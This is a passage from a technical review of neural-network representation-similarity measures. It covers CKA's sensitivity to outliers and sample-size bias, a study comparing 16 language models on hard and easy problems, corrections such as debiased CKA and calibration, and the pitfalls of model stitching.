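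Davari and colleagues produced maps that resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, from networks with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. Accuracy was also similar on unfamiliar data. On corrupted images, the original convolutional network averaged 66.0%, and the three networks retrained with linear CKA averaged between 65.5% and 66.0%.

Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become alike under CKA, and found that some images from one class had moved far away from everything else. Training had produced this subset translation even though the procedure did not specify how the activations should change. In this case the shift raised CKA, because two layers with the same distant points have similarity tables with the same dominant pattern.

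Making the layers different sometimes reduced performance, by 3.5 points in the vision transformer. It is also unsurprising that a network can change internally while its outputs stay much the same. The same procedure might well work against other indices, and Davari and colleagues urge caution with those too. The experiment most weakens the case for using a CKA map to predict how a network will perform.

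### Block structure arises without tampering

Large networks can develop dominant points in ordinary training. In 2021, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found that the CKA maps of very deep or wide image classifiers contain a large block of consecutive layers that look nearly identical, which they called the block structure. It appears when a network is large relative to its training set, and one interpretation was that the layers in the block were redundant.

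The layers of the block were very similar within one network, but the blocks of two networks that differed only in their random seed were very dissimilar. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced both facts to a small group of images they call dominant datapoints.

In the block's layers, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance, so CKA compares little more than the two layers' first components. Nguyen and colleagues measured how far each image lay along that component. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These few looked alike, with blue backgrounds in one network trained on CIFAR-10 and white backgrounds in another trained with a different seed. Plain blue images produced even larger activations in the first network, but plain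 white images did not.

Nguyen and colleagues then removed the 10% most dominant images and recomputed the map. The block disappeared in all three networks they examined, and in one of them removing 1% was enough. The networks had not changed, so the block came entirely from those images.

The same few images thus made layers within a network look alike and separately trained networks look different, although the networks performed similarly well. Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty whenever the first component accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variance. The block structure disappeared without any loss of accuracy, so a network does not need a dominant component to perform well, though the original networks may still have used theirs.

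Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks trained on small image collections and left language models for later work. Language models also have similar outliers. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports abnormally large activations at the start of a text and at tokens (the units of text a language model processes) with little meaning, such as full stops. Changing the architecture may not remove these outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that they reappeared in two small language models, inside a separate, protected channel for the models' answers.

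Neither paper measured CKA. Its formula suggests that, if the comparison includes these tokens, two models that both have the outlier may look alike even if they differ at the other tokens, and a model without the outlier may look very different from one that has it.

### What CKA gets right

CKA's lower value is correct in these cases because it reflects a real change in the representation. A subset translation moves some inputs far from the others, which changes the pattern of dot products. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls this pattern "global second-order geometry".

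The change also matters for function in one sense. Xiong and colleagues note that the distance counterpart of CKA reflects how much random linear readouts differ on average. Most random readouts depend at least slightly on the direction of the shift, so a large enough shift changes their results. The network's next layer is one particular readout and need not depend on that direction at all, so CKA can be misleading about it even when it is right about readouts in general.

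Treating a statement about geometry as one about function is still a common mistake. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), which proposes a way to compress language models by merging layers, states that "CKA captures functional equivalence rather than weight-space similarity". Its method falls back on CKA to choose which layers to merge in four of the thirteen models tested. In those models, a dominant token could make two layers look interchangeable when they are not.

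Even without outliers, a low value is compatible with equal function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that the linear CKA of two networks that compute exactly the same function need not approach 1, for instance because one of them duplicates some features. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong, irrelevant noise spread over many neurons lowers CKA. For the example with 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 25, its derivation gives a value of about 0.05.

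Davari and colleagues also became more measured about CKA. A workshop version of their paper, from earlier in 2022, was titled *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning*. In the final version, they say they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA as a similarity measure and that some of the problematic shifts may not occur in many applications. They are most worried about networks whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as models downloaded from the internet.

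### Proposed remedies

Davari and colleagues recommend using several indices together and mention Procrustes distance as a useful addition, but it helps only to a limited extent. In the single-outlier example, it reacts more slowly than CKA because it gives less extra weight to large components. An outlier far enough away to halve CKA raises the squared Procrustes distance to about 0.28 on its scale of 0 to 2. As the outlier moves further away, however, the distance approaches 1.98, which also indicates a large difference.

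The corrected estimator of CKA does not help either, because it corrects a separate problem, the bias from small samples. Nguyen and colleagues used an unbiased estimate of the quantities from which CKA is calculated, and the block structure still appeared.

A more promising approach is to compare only close neighbours, since points that move together stay close to each other. RBF versions of CKA with a narrow bandwidth do this to some extent. In the test with two cubes, the shift did not affect CKA when the bandwidth was 0.2 times the median distance between points. But Davari and colleagues and Kornblith and colleagues both found that CKA is much less informative in general with a bandwidth this narrow.

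In *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) proposed MKA, an index that links each input only to its nearest neighbours and fixes the total strength of its links. They repeated the test with two separated clusters. CKA fell as the clusters moved apart, even with a smaller bandwidth, while MKA and a simpler version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours both settled at high values. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the block structure faded with the simpler version and disappeared with MKA.

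On the *ReSi* benchmark, however, the gain depended on the type of data. MKA had the best average rank for images, but ordinary CKA was clearly the best for language. Islam and colleagues ran only part of the benchmark, with two language models and one language dataset, though their language result agrees with the original ranking.

An index based on nearest neighbours can also miss a change in behaviour. Suppose a whole class moves across the classifier's boundary into an empty region. Every input keeps its neighbours, so the index barely changes, but the network now misclassifies the entire class. Because the index ignores the distances between groups, it avoids false alarms about harmless shifts but also misses harmful ones like this.

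Another option is to use only the order of distances. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes an index that checks, for triplets of inputs, whether the same one of two inputs is closer to the third in both representations. However far a single outlier moves, it can affect only the triplets that include it, or about 0.03% of them with 10,000 inputs. The index also detects swaps of points within a cluster. But like the other indices, it is calculated without using the network's later layers, so it cannot distinguish a shift that affects the output from one that does not.

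## Sixteen language models that look most alike on the problems they fail

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026), a May preprint by the researchers who ran the system-prompt experiments described earlier, compared 16 ordinary language models on 800 reasoning problems. CKA and behaviour conflicted, though nobody had edited the models to cause this. The models' representations were more alike on the problems that most of them got wrong than on those that most of them got right. If similar representations were a sign of shared understanding, we would expect the opposite.

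### The experiment

Fourteen of the models have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and come from eight families, including Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA. Usama and Chang used the other two, which have 70 and 72 billion, to check whether the result holds for larger models. They took 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (mathematics word problems), ARC-Challenge (science questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene).

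They called a problem hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it and easy if at least ten did, which gave 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones. For each group of problems, they recorded the models' activations at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began, and averaged linear CKA over all 91 pairs of models.

| Measure | Hard | Easy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, 14 models | 0.897 | 0.830 | +0.067 |
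| CKA, with the two largest models added | 0.901 | 0.839 | +0.062 |
| CKA, four models without instruction training | 0.962 | 0.827 | +0.135 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, 14 models | 0.645 | 0.584 | +0.061 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of a problem's closest neighbours that two models have in common. For the four models without instruction training, "hard" means that none of them solved the problem and "easy" that all four did. (The paper gives that difference as 0.117, which does not match its own two values.)

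The pattern varied by benchmark. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science and 0.084 on TruthfulQA, but by only 0.007 on HellaSwag. In mathematics it was lower on hard problems, at 0.76 compared with 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They admit they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

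Models looked more alike when they gave different answers than when they gave the same one. CKA averaged 0.951 on problems where two models' answers differed and 0.906 where they matched. The highest value, 0.959, was for problems that both models got wrong.

Their explanation is that on hard problems a model spreads its attention over the whole prompt instead of concentrating it on a few tokens. Every model then computes something close to an average of the prompt, and these averages are similar across models. In the six models they checked, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.48 in absolute value. But attention can also spread over more tokens when the prompt is longer, so if harder problems have longer prompts, that could produce the same correlation.

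### Before and after the "decision"

Usama and Chang then split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA fell from 0.875 before this point to 0.274 after it, and the drop was more than 0.4 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that models are similar in how they encode a question but not in how they produce an answer.

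The fall in CKA is large, but "decision" is too strong a word for the point where it happens. A probe may detect that a problem is difficult long before the model settles on an answer. Some divergence in the last layers is also expected, because they prepare the next token and the models have different vocabularies. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the split.

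Another experiment tested whether the models share information about their own correctness. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness from its activations was right 66% of the time when applied to another model. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the gain is about three percentage points. A probe could achieve that gain by recognising which benchmark a question came from, if the models do better on some benchmarks than on others.

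When Usama and Chang removed the directions that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed. That test used few problems, because only five of the 800 had been solved by all 14 models. In a larger test on problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed. They take this as evidence that the models hold the information without using it. Probes can find information that a model doesn't use, but this probe was so weak that its directions may have had little to do with correctness.

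### Fewer problems than neurons

The hard group has only 201 problems, while the models have thousands of neurons per layer, so the small-sample bias mentioned in the first section could be severe. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. Two unrelated networks will therefore both produce tables with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which is enough to make CKA high.

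For two sets of independent Gaussian noise, each with $p$ neurons and $n$ inputs, the expected value is roughly

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{noise}}\approx\frac{p}{p+n}.$$

This is a simplified form of an approximation given by Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. For 4,096 neurons, the width of Mistral-7B, and 201 inputs, the formula gives about 0.95. Usama and Chang don't report this figure, but it is higher than their 0.897 for hard problems. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured CKA between sets of noise. With 8,192 neurons and 200 inputs they got 0.976, the value the formula predicts.

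CKA is inflated much less for real activations than for noise, because real activations vary mainly along a small number of directions. For real activations, the formula should use the effective number of dimensions instead of $p$. The participation ratio from the previous section estimates this number. If it is 50, two unrelated representations of 201 inputs would have a CKA of about 0.20.

The corrected estimator, usually called debiased CKA, leaves the diagonals out. Write $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the two tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero, and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones. The overlap between the tables is then

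$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right],$$

and debiased CKA is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. The second and third terms do the centring. Unlike ordinary CKA, the result can be negative, and for unrelated representations it is close to zero. In the noise test by Tang and colleagues, it was 0.001.

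Murphy and colleagues showed what can go wrong without this correction by comparing two image classifiers with recordings of human brain activity, which typically contain many measurements per image but cover few images. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that each image was paired with the brain's response to a different one. Shuffling hardly changed ordinary CKA for the brain scans and did not change it at all for the magnetic recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it was slightly above zero for the scans and still zero for the magnetic recordings. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) similarly reports that adding noise to a language model's representation raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

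### How much of the difference is bias?

Tang and colleagues also calculated both versions of CKA for real language models similar to the ones in Usama and Chang's study. They used 200 questions from TruthfulQA and 14 models, namely the base and instruction-trained versions of seven models. Between unrelated models, CKA fell from 0.718 to 0.646 after debiasing. These two numbers allow a rough estimate of the inflation in other studies. If $c$ is the debiased value and $D$ the effective number of dimensions, ordinary CKA should be about

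$$\frac{D+nc}{D+n},$$

and the two values fit if $D$ is about 50. With the same $D$, the formula predicts 0.84 for the base and instruction-trained versions of the same model, whose debiased CKA was 0.801. The measured value was 0.843.

The formula lowers CKA on Usama and Chang's problems from 0.897 to about 0.87 for the hard ones and from 0.830 to about 0.79 for the easy ones. This estimate is calculated from published averages and appears in neither paper. The difference between the groups does not shrink, because the groups are almost the same size and the bias affects them about equally. Bias could still explain the whole difference if activations had about four times as many effective dimensions on hard problems as on easy ones. That seems unlikely, but it would be easy to measure.

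Usama and Chang point out that nearest-neighbour overlap also supports them. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* includes a proof that the overlap for unrelated representations is $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours and $n$ is the number of problems, regardless of how many neurons there are. For five neighbours that is about 2.5% on the hard problems and 2.2% on the easy ones, far below the measured 64.5% and 58.4%.

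On the five problems that every model solved, CKA was 0.912, higher than for the hard group. Usama and Chang describe the overall pattern as U-shaped, while noting that five is a small sample. But with five inputs and 50 effective dimensions, completely unrelated representations would also have a CKA of about 0.91, so we can't infer anything about the models from the high value on these problems.

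### Untrained models score higher than trained ones

Usama and Chang also repeated the comparison with models whose weights were random. Over all 800 problems, average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. They conclude that training makes models less similar, and that much of the similarity between trained models comes from their shared architecture.

Bias from the sample size cannot produce 0.864 by itself. With 800 inputs, pure noise across 5,120 neurons, the width of the widest of the 14 models, would only just reach that value, and most of the models are narrower. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher without training (0.592) than with it (0.435). The untrained models must therefore have something in common, and an obvious candidate is the prompts. Two questions that share many words produce similar activations in almost any network. The prompts came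 from four benchmarks, and vocabulary alone is probably enough to make a random network's activations differ between mathematics problems and science questions.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, had already found this problem in image classifiers. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to a trained one, and compared the first layers on 20 photographs. CKA was 0.99 between the random networks, but only 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned copy of it.

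Their correction removes the part of each table that the inputs themselves can explain:

1. Build a third table, $K^0$, from the similarities between the raw inputs, such as the dot products of their pixels.
2. For each network, find the multiple $\alpha$ of $K^0$ that best fits the network's own table $K$.
3. Subtract it, leaving $K-\alpha K^0$.
4. Remove any negative eigenvalues from what remains, so that it is a valid table of dot products, and compute CKA as usual.

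After the correction, CKA was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the related ones, which is the right order.

The correction works mainly in early layers. In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether pairs of trained networks scored significantly higher than pairs of random ones in each of a network's eight blocks. Corrected CKA succeeded for every pair in the first four blocks, while ordinary CKA began to fail in the third. From the fifth block on, both versions failed almost completely. The raw similarity between inputs is also less clearly defined for text, which has no pixels to multiply. And if two networks have both learned to preserve some feature of the input, the correction may remove real similarity.

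Other researchers have found the opposite of Usama and Chang's result, with trained models more similar to each other than untrained ones. Tang and colleagues measured an average debiased CKA of 0.69 for seven unrelated language models with training and 0.46 without. *The Platonic Defense* (2026), which studies encoders trained without labels, reports 30 to 100 times more similarity between trained models than between untrained ones.

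A small experiment by Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, suggests how the choice of index can reverse the answer. He compared two language models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, on a few dozen words and phrases:

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
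| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Cárdenas Piepereit blames a few very large activations, which dominate CKA and Procrustes (scaled here so that higher means more alike) in trained models. The bias formula fits this explanation because inflation grows with the number of effective dimensions. That number is small when a few directions dominate a representation, and larger in an untrained model, whose activations are spread more evenly. With so few inputs, ordinary CKA could be around 0.8 for untrained models that have nothing in common.

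The claim that training makes language models less alike is therefore doubtful. It rests on one study that mixed four benchmarks and did not debias CKA, although nearest-neighbour overlap agreed with CKA in that study. There is better evidence that two transformers can look fairly similar on the same text before training. Tang and colleagues' untrained models had an average CKA of 0.46 even after debiasing.

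### Similarity depends on which inputs are compared

The inputs can also make two trained networks look alike even though the networks rely on entirely different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with RSA in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* and called it the mimic effect.

They first trained a network normally on CIFAR-10 and measured how far apart it placed the ten classes. Then they added one coloured pixel to every image, in a position that indicated the class. They chose the ten positions so that classes the first network placed close together also had pixels close together. A second network, trained on these images, learned to use only the pixel. Its accuracy was perfect with the pixel and close to chance without it.

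RSA between the two networks was nearly as high as between two normally trained networks on images with the pixel, but low on ordinary images. It was also much lower when the distances between pixel positions had no relation to the first network's distances between classes, although the second network still only detected the pixel. Dujmović and colleagues similarly found that a network that used only a small patch in each image matched recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did.

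Few datasets contain a pixel added to produce a misleading RSA score, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that a similar problem arises naturally. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three. A network that uses only texture may therefore arrange the classes in much the same way as one that uses only shape.

They also describe a "modulation effect", in which the similarity between the same two systems changes with the inputs used to measure it. This matters for Usama and Chang's main result because hard and easy problems are different sets of inputs, so CKA can differ between them even if the models process both in the same way.

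The mix of benchmarks could account for much of the overall difference of +0.067 if the hard group contains more of one benchmark and the easy group more of another. The four differences within benchmarks (+0.110, +0.084, +0.007 and −0.122) average only +0.02, less than a third of the overall figure.

The differences within benchmarks come from smaller groups, with about 50 problems each on average, and the group sizes may be very unequal. If a benchmark had 120 hard problems and 20 easy ones, with a true similarity of 0.75 on both and 50 effective dimensions, ordinary CKA would be about 0.82 on the hard problems and 0.93 on the easy ones. That gap is nearly as large as the reversal in mathematics, so the reversal may not need an explanation in terms of arithmetic. Usama and Chang also found the reversal with nearest-neighbour overlap, but the overlap expected by chance is also higher in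 small groups, reaching 26% for five neighbours among 20 problems.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. At least in science and on TruthfulQA, these models look no less alike on problems that most of them fail, so a high CKA on a set of problems is no evidence that the models can solve them. Debiased CKA on equal numbers of hard and easy problems from the same benchmark would show more clearly whether hard problems make models more alike. The study provides little evidence about reasoning, since its measurements come from a single token before the answer begins.

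### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Usama and Chang present their results as a challenge to a well-known idea about why separately trained networks resemble each other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where people see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and text are two kinds of shadow, and a network that learns enough from either will represent the same world.

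Usama and Chang argue that models should then be most alike on the problems they solve, since those are where they represent reality successfully. But the hypothesis is about what happens as models become more capable, and Usama and Chang compared the same models on different problems. Their result therefore challenges an extension of the hypothesis more than the hypothesis itself.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić tested this more directly in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They compared 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model on 1,024 images with matching text. They identified two reasons larger models can look more alike without being more alike. One is the bias already described, which grows with the number of neurons. The other is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have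 more pairs of layers to compare, so their best match tends to be higher by chance.

Their remedy works for any similarity index. Shuffle the inputs of one model so that they no longer correspond to the other's, calculate the index again, and repeat this many times. If the study reports the best match over all layers, find the best match in each shuffled version too. Then take the value $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and rescale the real result $s$ as

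$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest value the index can take. A result no better than chance becomes 0, and a perfect match stays at 1.

This calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which inputs are close to each other, but not in the overall arrangement or even the exact distances between neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

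This is less damaging to the original proposal than it may seem, because CKA was never its best evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes Huh and colleagues as finding only "a very weak trend of alignment" with CKA. Studies also disagree somewhat about how much the calibration removes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses an index based on links that connect all the inputs into one network. It reports that agreement on this larger structure also survives calibration and generally grows with model size.

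Calibration by shuffling does not remove the similarity that two models take directly from their inputs. Shuffling breaks the match between inputs, so any similarity that depended on the match counts as real, even if it arises only because networks tend to give similar activations to similar prompts. To separate that similarity from what the models have learned, researchers still need untrained models for comparison, or a correction like the one by Cui and colleagues.

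## Stitched networks that work although they rely on different cues

Huh and colleagues also cited stitching as evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because the early layers of one network often work when joined to the late layers of another. Two research groups had already used stitching to question CKA in 2021. In 2025, other researchers stitched together networks that relied on entirely different cues, and the results worked just as well.

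### How stitching works

Call the network that supplies the early layers the sender, and the one that supplies the late layers the receiver. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train both networks and choose where to cut them, usually at the same position.
2. Keep the sender's layers before the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Put a small joining layer between the two halves.
4. Freeze everything else and train only the joining layer.
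5. Measure the stitched network's accuracy on test inputs and compare it with the receiver's own.

If $f_{\le\ell}$ is the sender up to layer $\ell$, $g_{>\ell}$ the receiver after that layer and $s$ the joining layer, the stitched network is

$$h(x)=g_{>\ell}\bigl(s(f_{\le\ell}(x))\bigr).$$

Stitching needs a joining layer because the two networks' neurons do not correspond. This layer is almost always linear, so that it can translate between the networks but cannot learn much itself. In a convolutional network, it also has to apply the same translation at every position in the image.

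There are two main ways to train the joining layer $s$. Task training adjusts $s$ until the stitched network's final outputs match the correct labels or the receiver's own outputs. Activation matching minimises $\lVert s(f_{\le\ell}(x))-g_{\le\ell}(x)\rVert$, so that $s$ reproduces what the receiver would normally have computed at that point. Activation matching needs no labels and is an ordinary least-squares problem. Task training is more permissive, because $s$ can pass on any activations that lead to the right answer.

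### The case against CKA

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak proposed it as a better tool than CKA. They trained the joining layer on the task and called the resulting loss of accuracy the stitching penalty. Image classifiers that differed only in their random seed could be cut at any layer and stitched with a penalty close to zero.

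One comparison was between a network trained on labelled CIFAR-10 images and one trained with SimCLR, which learns from images without labels. CKA between the two ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, and was lower than between two networks with different seeds. The stitching penalty was at most 3 percentage points, about the same as for different seeds.

CKA between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images fell as low as 0 in some layers. Yet early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver that had seen fewer. (The main text describes a receiver trained on 10,000 images and the appendix one trained on 5,000, so the two results may not concern the same pair.)

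Bansal and colleagues argued that CKA counts features the task does not need, such as neurons with random activations, which a joining layer can ignore. They also valued stitching because it is directional. If the sender raises the receiver's accuracy, the sender seems to have the better representation, whereas CKA can only show that the two representations differ.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021). They began with the joining layer that best matched the receiver's activations, then trained it further on the task. As the stitched network improved, CKA between the joining layer's output and the receiver's normal activations fell.

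Csiszárik and colleagues also stitched a network to itself with a joining layer that at first changed nothing, then trained that layer to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy, compared with an average of 0.92 for ordinary stitches between networks of this type. They warned that a similarity index does not necessarily indicate how well a stitched network will perform.

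But both experiments also show that a receiver can work well on activations quite unlike its own, so successful stitching is weaker evidence that two representations are alike.

### Layers that stitch too well

Hernandez and colleagues (2022) reported in a workshop paper, *Model Stitching*, that stitching could be unexpectedly accurate in small networks, even between distant layers. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, then tested stitching on a very easy case, a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself.

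CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance picked the right layer every time. Stitching with a joining layer trained on the task picked it only 64% of the time in convolutional networks and 24% in vision transformers. Some of these failures may be near-ties, since many pairs of layers stitched almost perfectly and small differences then determined which layer was picked. Even so, stitching is not much use for telling layers apart if it rates most of them as equally similar.

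Balogh and Jelasity argue that a joining layer trained on the task produces activations outside the receiver's normal range that happen to give the right answers. Stitching by matching activations passed the test within a network every time. Between convolutional networks with different seeds, it found the corresponding layer 66% of the time, compared with 35% for training on the task and 96% for CKA.

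### Networks that use colour and networks that use shape

These results raised doubts about stitching, but nobody knew which features the networks used. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, controlled this by training networks on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. In one dataset, each digit always had the same colour, so a network could use either cue. In others, only one of these cues indicated the class. The last dataset had plain patches of colour with no digit.

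They then stitched these networks to one that had learned to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds. They trained and tested the joining layer on images where digit and colour agreed. These are the accuracies on such images, with the cut near the start of the network:

| Network | Alone | As sender to the digit network | As receiver from the digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour agree | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
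| Digit only | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour only, random digits present | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Plain colour patches | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

The network trained on plain colour was never shown a digit, but stitching its early layers into the digit network raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%. By the usual standard, the two networks are fully compatible. Almudévar and Ortega require stitching in both directions for a claim of equivalence, but even that does not reveal that the networks rely on different cues.

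The table is also evidence against the idea that a better sender has a better representation. The plain-colour and digit networks each improved the other, so each would need a better representation than the other, which is impossible. Even stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy, so the joining layer did more than translate between representations.

One objection is that the colour network's early layers may still pass on the digit's shape, even if that network does not use it. To test this, Smith and colleagues stitched a plain-colour sender to a receiver trained on grey digits, which it had classified with 99.0% accuracy. They trained and tested the joining layer on colour patches alone, so there was no digit shape to pass on. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy wherever they made the cut.

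### What the joining layer learns

Smith and colleagues think stitching succeeds largely because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, one for each class. The joining layer only has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired answer. With ten classes, let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{10}$ be the centres of the sender's clusters and $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$ any activations to which the receiver responds with the ten correct labels. If the centres are linearly independent, as ten points in hundreds of dimensions usually are, there is always a matrix $M$ with

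$$M\mu_k=t_k\qquad\text{for every }k.$$

It doesn't matter whether the clusters came from colours, shapes or sounds. A joining layer in a convolutional network is more constrained than $M$ because it must treat every position in the image alike, so stitching may not work at every cut.

Two experiments support this explanation. In one, Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself but shifted the labels, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. The joining layer learned to rename the classes, and at later cuts the stitched network was about as accurate as the original. In the other, they used no sender. They picked a random point for each class, scattered noisy copies around it, and fed these to the joining layer in place of activations. The digit network classified them as accurately as it did real images.

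They repeated the idea with larger networks, including one trained to recognise ten species of bird from recordings of their songs, and one trained on "stylised" photographs whose textures no longer indicate the object. The table gives accuracy at six cuts, from the earliest to the last:

| Sender → receiver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → photographs | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
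| Photographs → birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Photographs → stylised | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylised → photographs | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

The birdsong result is weaker than it sounds. The stitched network beat the receiver only at the last cut, where only the receiver's final linear classifier remains. If that classifier is a matrix $W$ with ten independent rows, then its product with the stitching matrix, $WM$, can be any linear classifier of the sender's activations. Stitching at this point is therefore the same as training a linear probe on the sender, so the birdsong network contributes nothing. The noise result is more convincing because the receiver still had several of its own layers after the third cut.

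The failure in the last row is hard to interpret. Perhaps no linear joining layer could have worked, or training may not have found one. Smith and colleagues did not tune the training in these experiments, and they suspect the stylised network was too inaccurate to form clear clusters.

A more restricted joining layer does not obviously solve the problem. With a mild penalty on large weights in that layer, a colour network still stitched to a digit network with at least 99.9% accuracy. Stronger penalties also stopped the colour network from stitching reliably to itself.

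Bansal and colleagues anticipated that the joining layer might learn the task, so they used an untrained sender as a control. On CIFAR-10 the stitching penalty for this control was high, especially at later cuts. But when Smith and colleagues fed plain colour patches through an untrained sender, the stitched network was 100% accurate at every cut, because random layers preserve colour well enough to keep the clusters apart. The control is therefore useful only for the task it is run on, much like the controls for a probe that learns the task itself.

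### Adding the sender's blind spots to the test

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a remedy based on what the sender ignores. If two networks use the same features, then two images that look identical to the sender should also look much the same to the receiver. Their test changes the images used to train the joining layer:

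1. For each training image $x$, start with an image of random noise.
2. Adjust its pixels until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same as for $x$. Call the result $x'$.
3. Train the joining layer on $x'$, using the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

With activation matching, for example, the objective changes from $\lVert s(f_{\le\ell}(x))-g_{\le\ell}(x)\rVert$ to $\lVert s(f_{\le\ell}(x'))-g_{\le\ell}(x')\rVert$. The joining layer's input hardly changes, since $f_{\le\ell}(x')\approx f_{\le\ell}(x)$, but the target changes unless the receiver also responds to $x'$ as it does to $x$.

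If the sender classifies images by one coloured pixel, $x'$ could be noise containing that pixel. A receiver that relies on shape will respond to the noise, and the joining layer will learn a translation that fails on real photographs. The target has to come from the receiver, because with the correct labels as targets, $x'$ has the same label as $x$ and the test is no stricter than before.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this with CIFAR-10 classifiers, measuring how closely the stitched network's predicted probabilities agreed with the receiver's. One sender had learned to use coloured pixels that indicated the class. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement at later cuts, even when they trained the joining layer to match activations. So activation matching, which had done better in Balogh and Jelasity's tests, was not enough to distinguish the networks. Under the new test, agreement for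 the pixel network quickly fell to chance.

Ordinary joining layers also learned to use added coloured pixels that neither network had seen in training. The new procedure greatly reduced this and often almost eliminated it. Ordinary stitching had also made networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes) look similar to normal networks, but the new procedure revealed differences between them.

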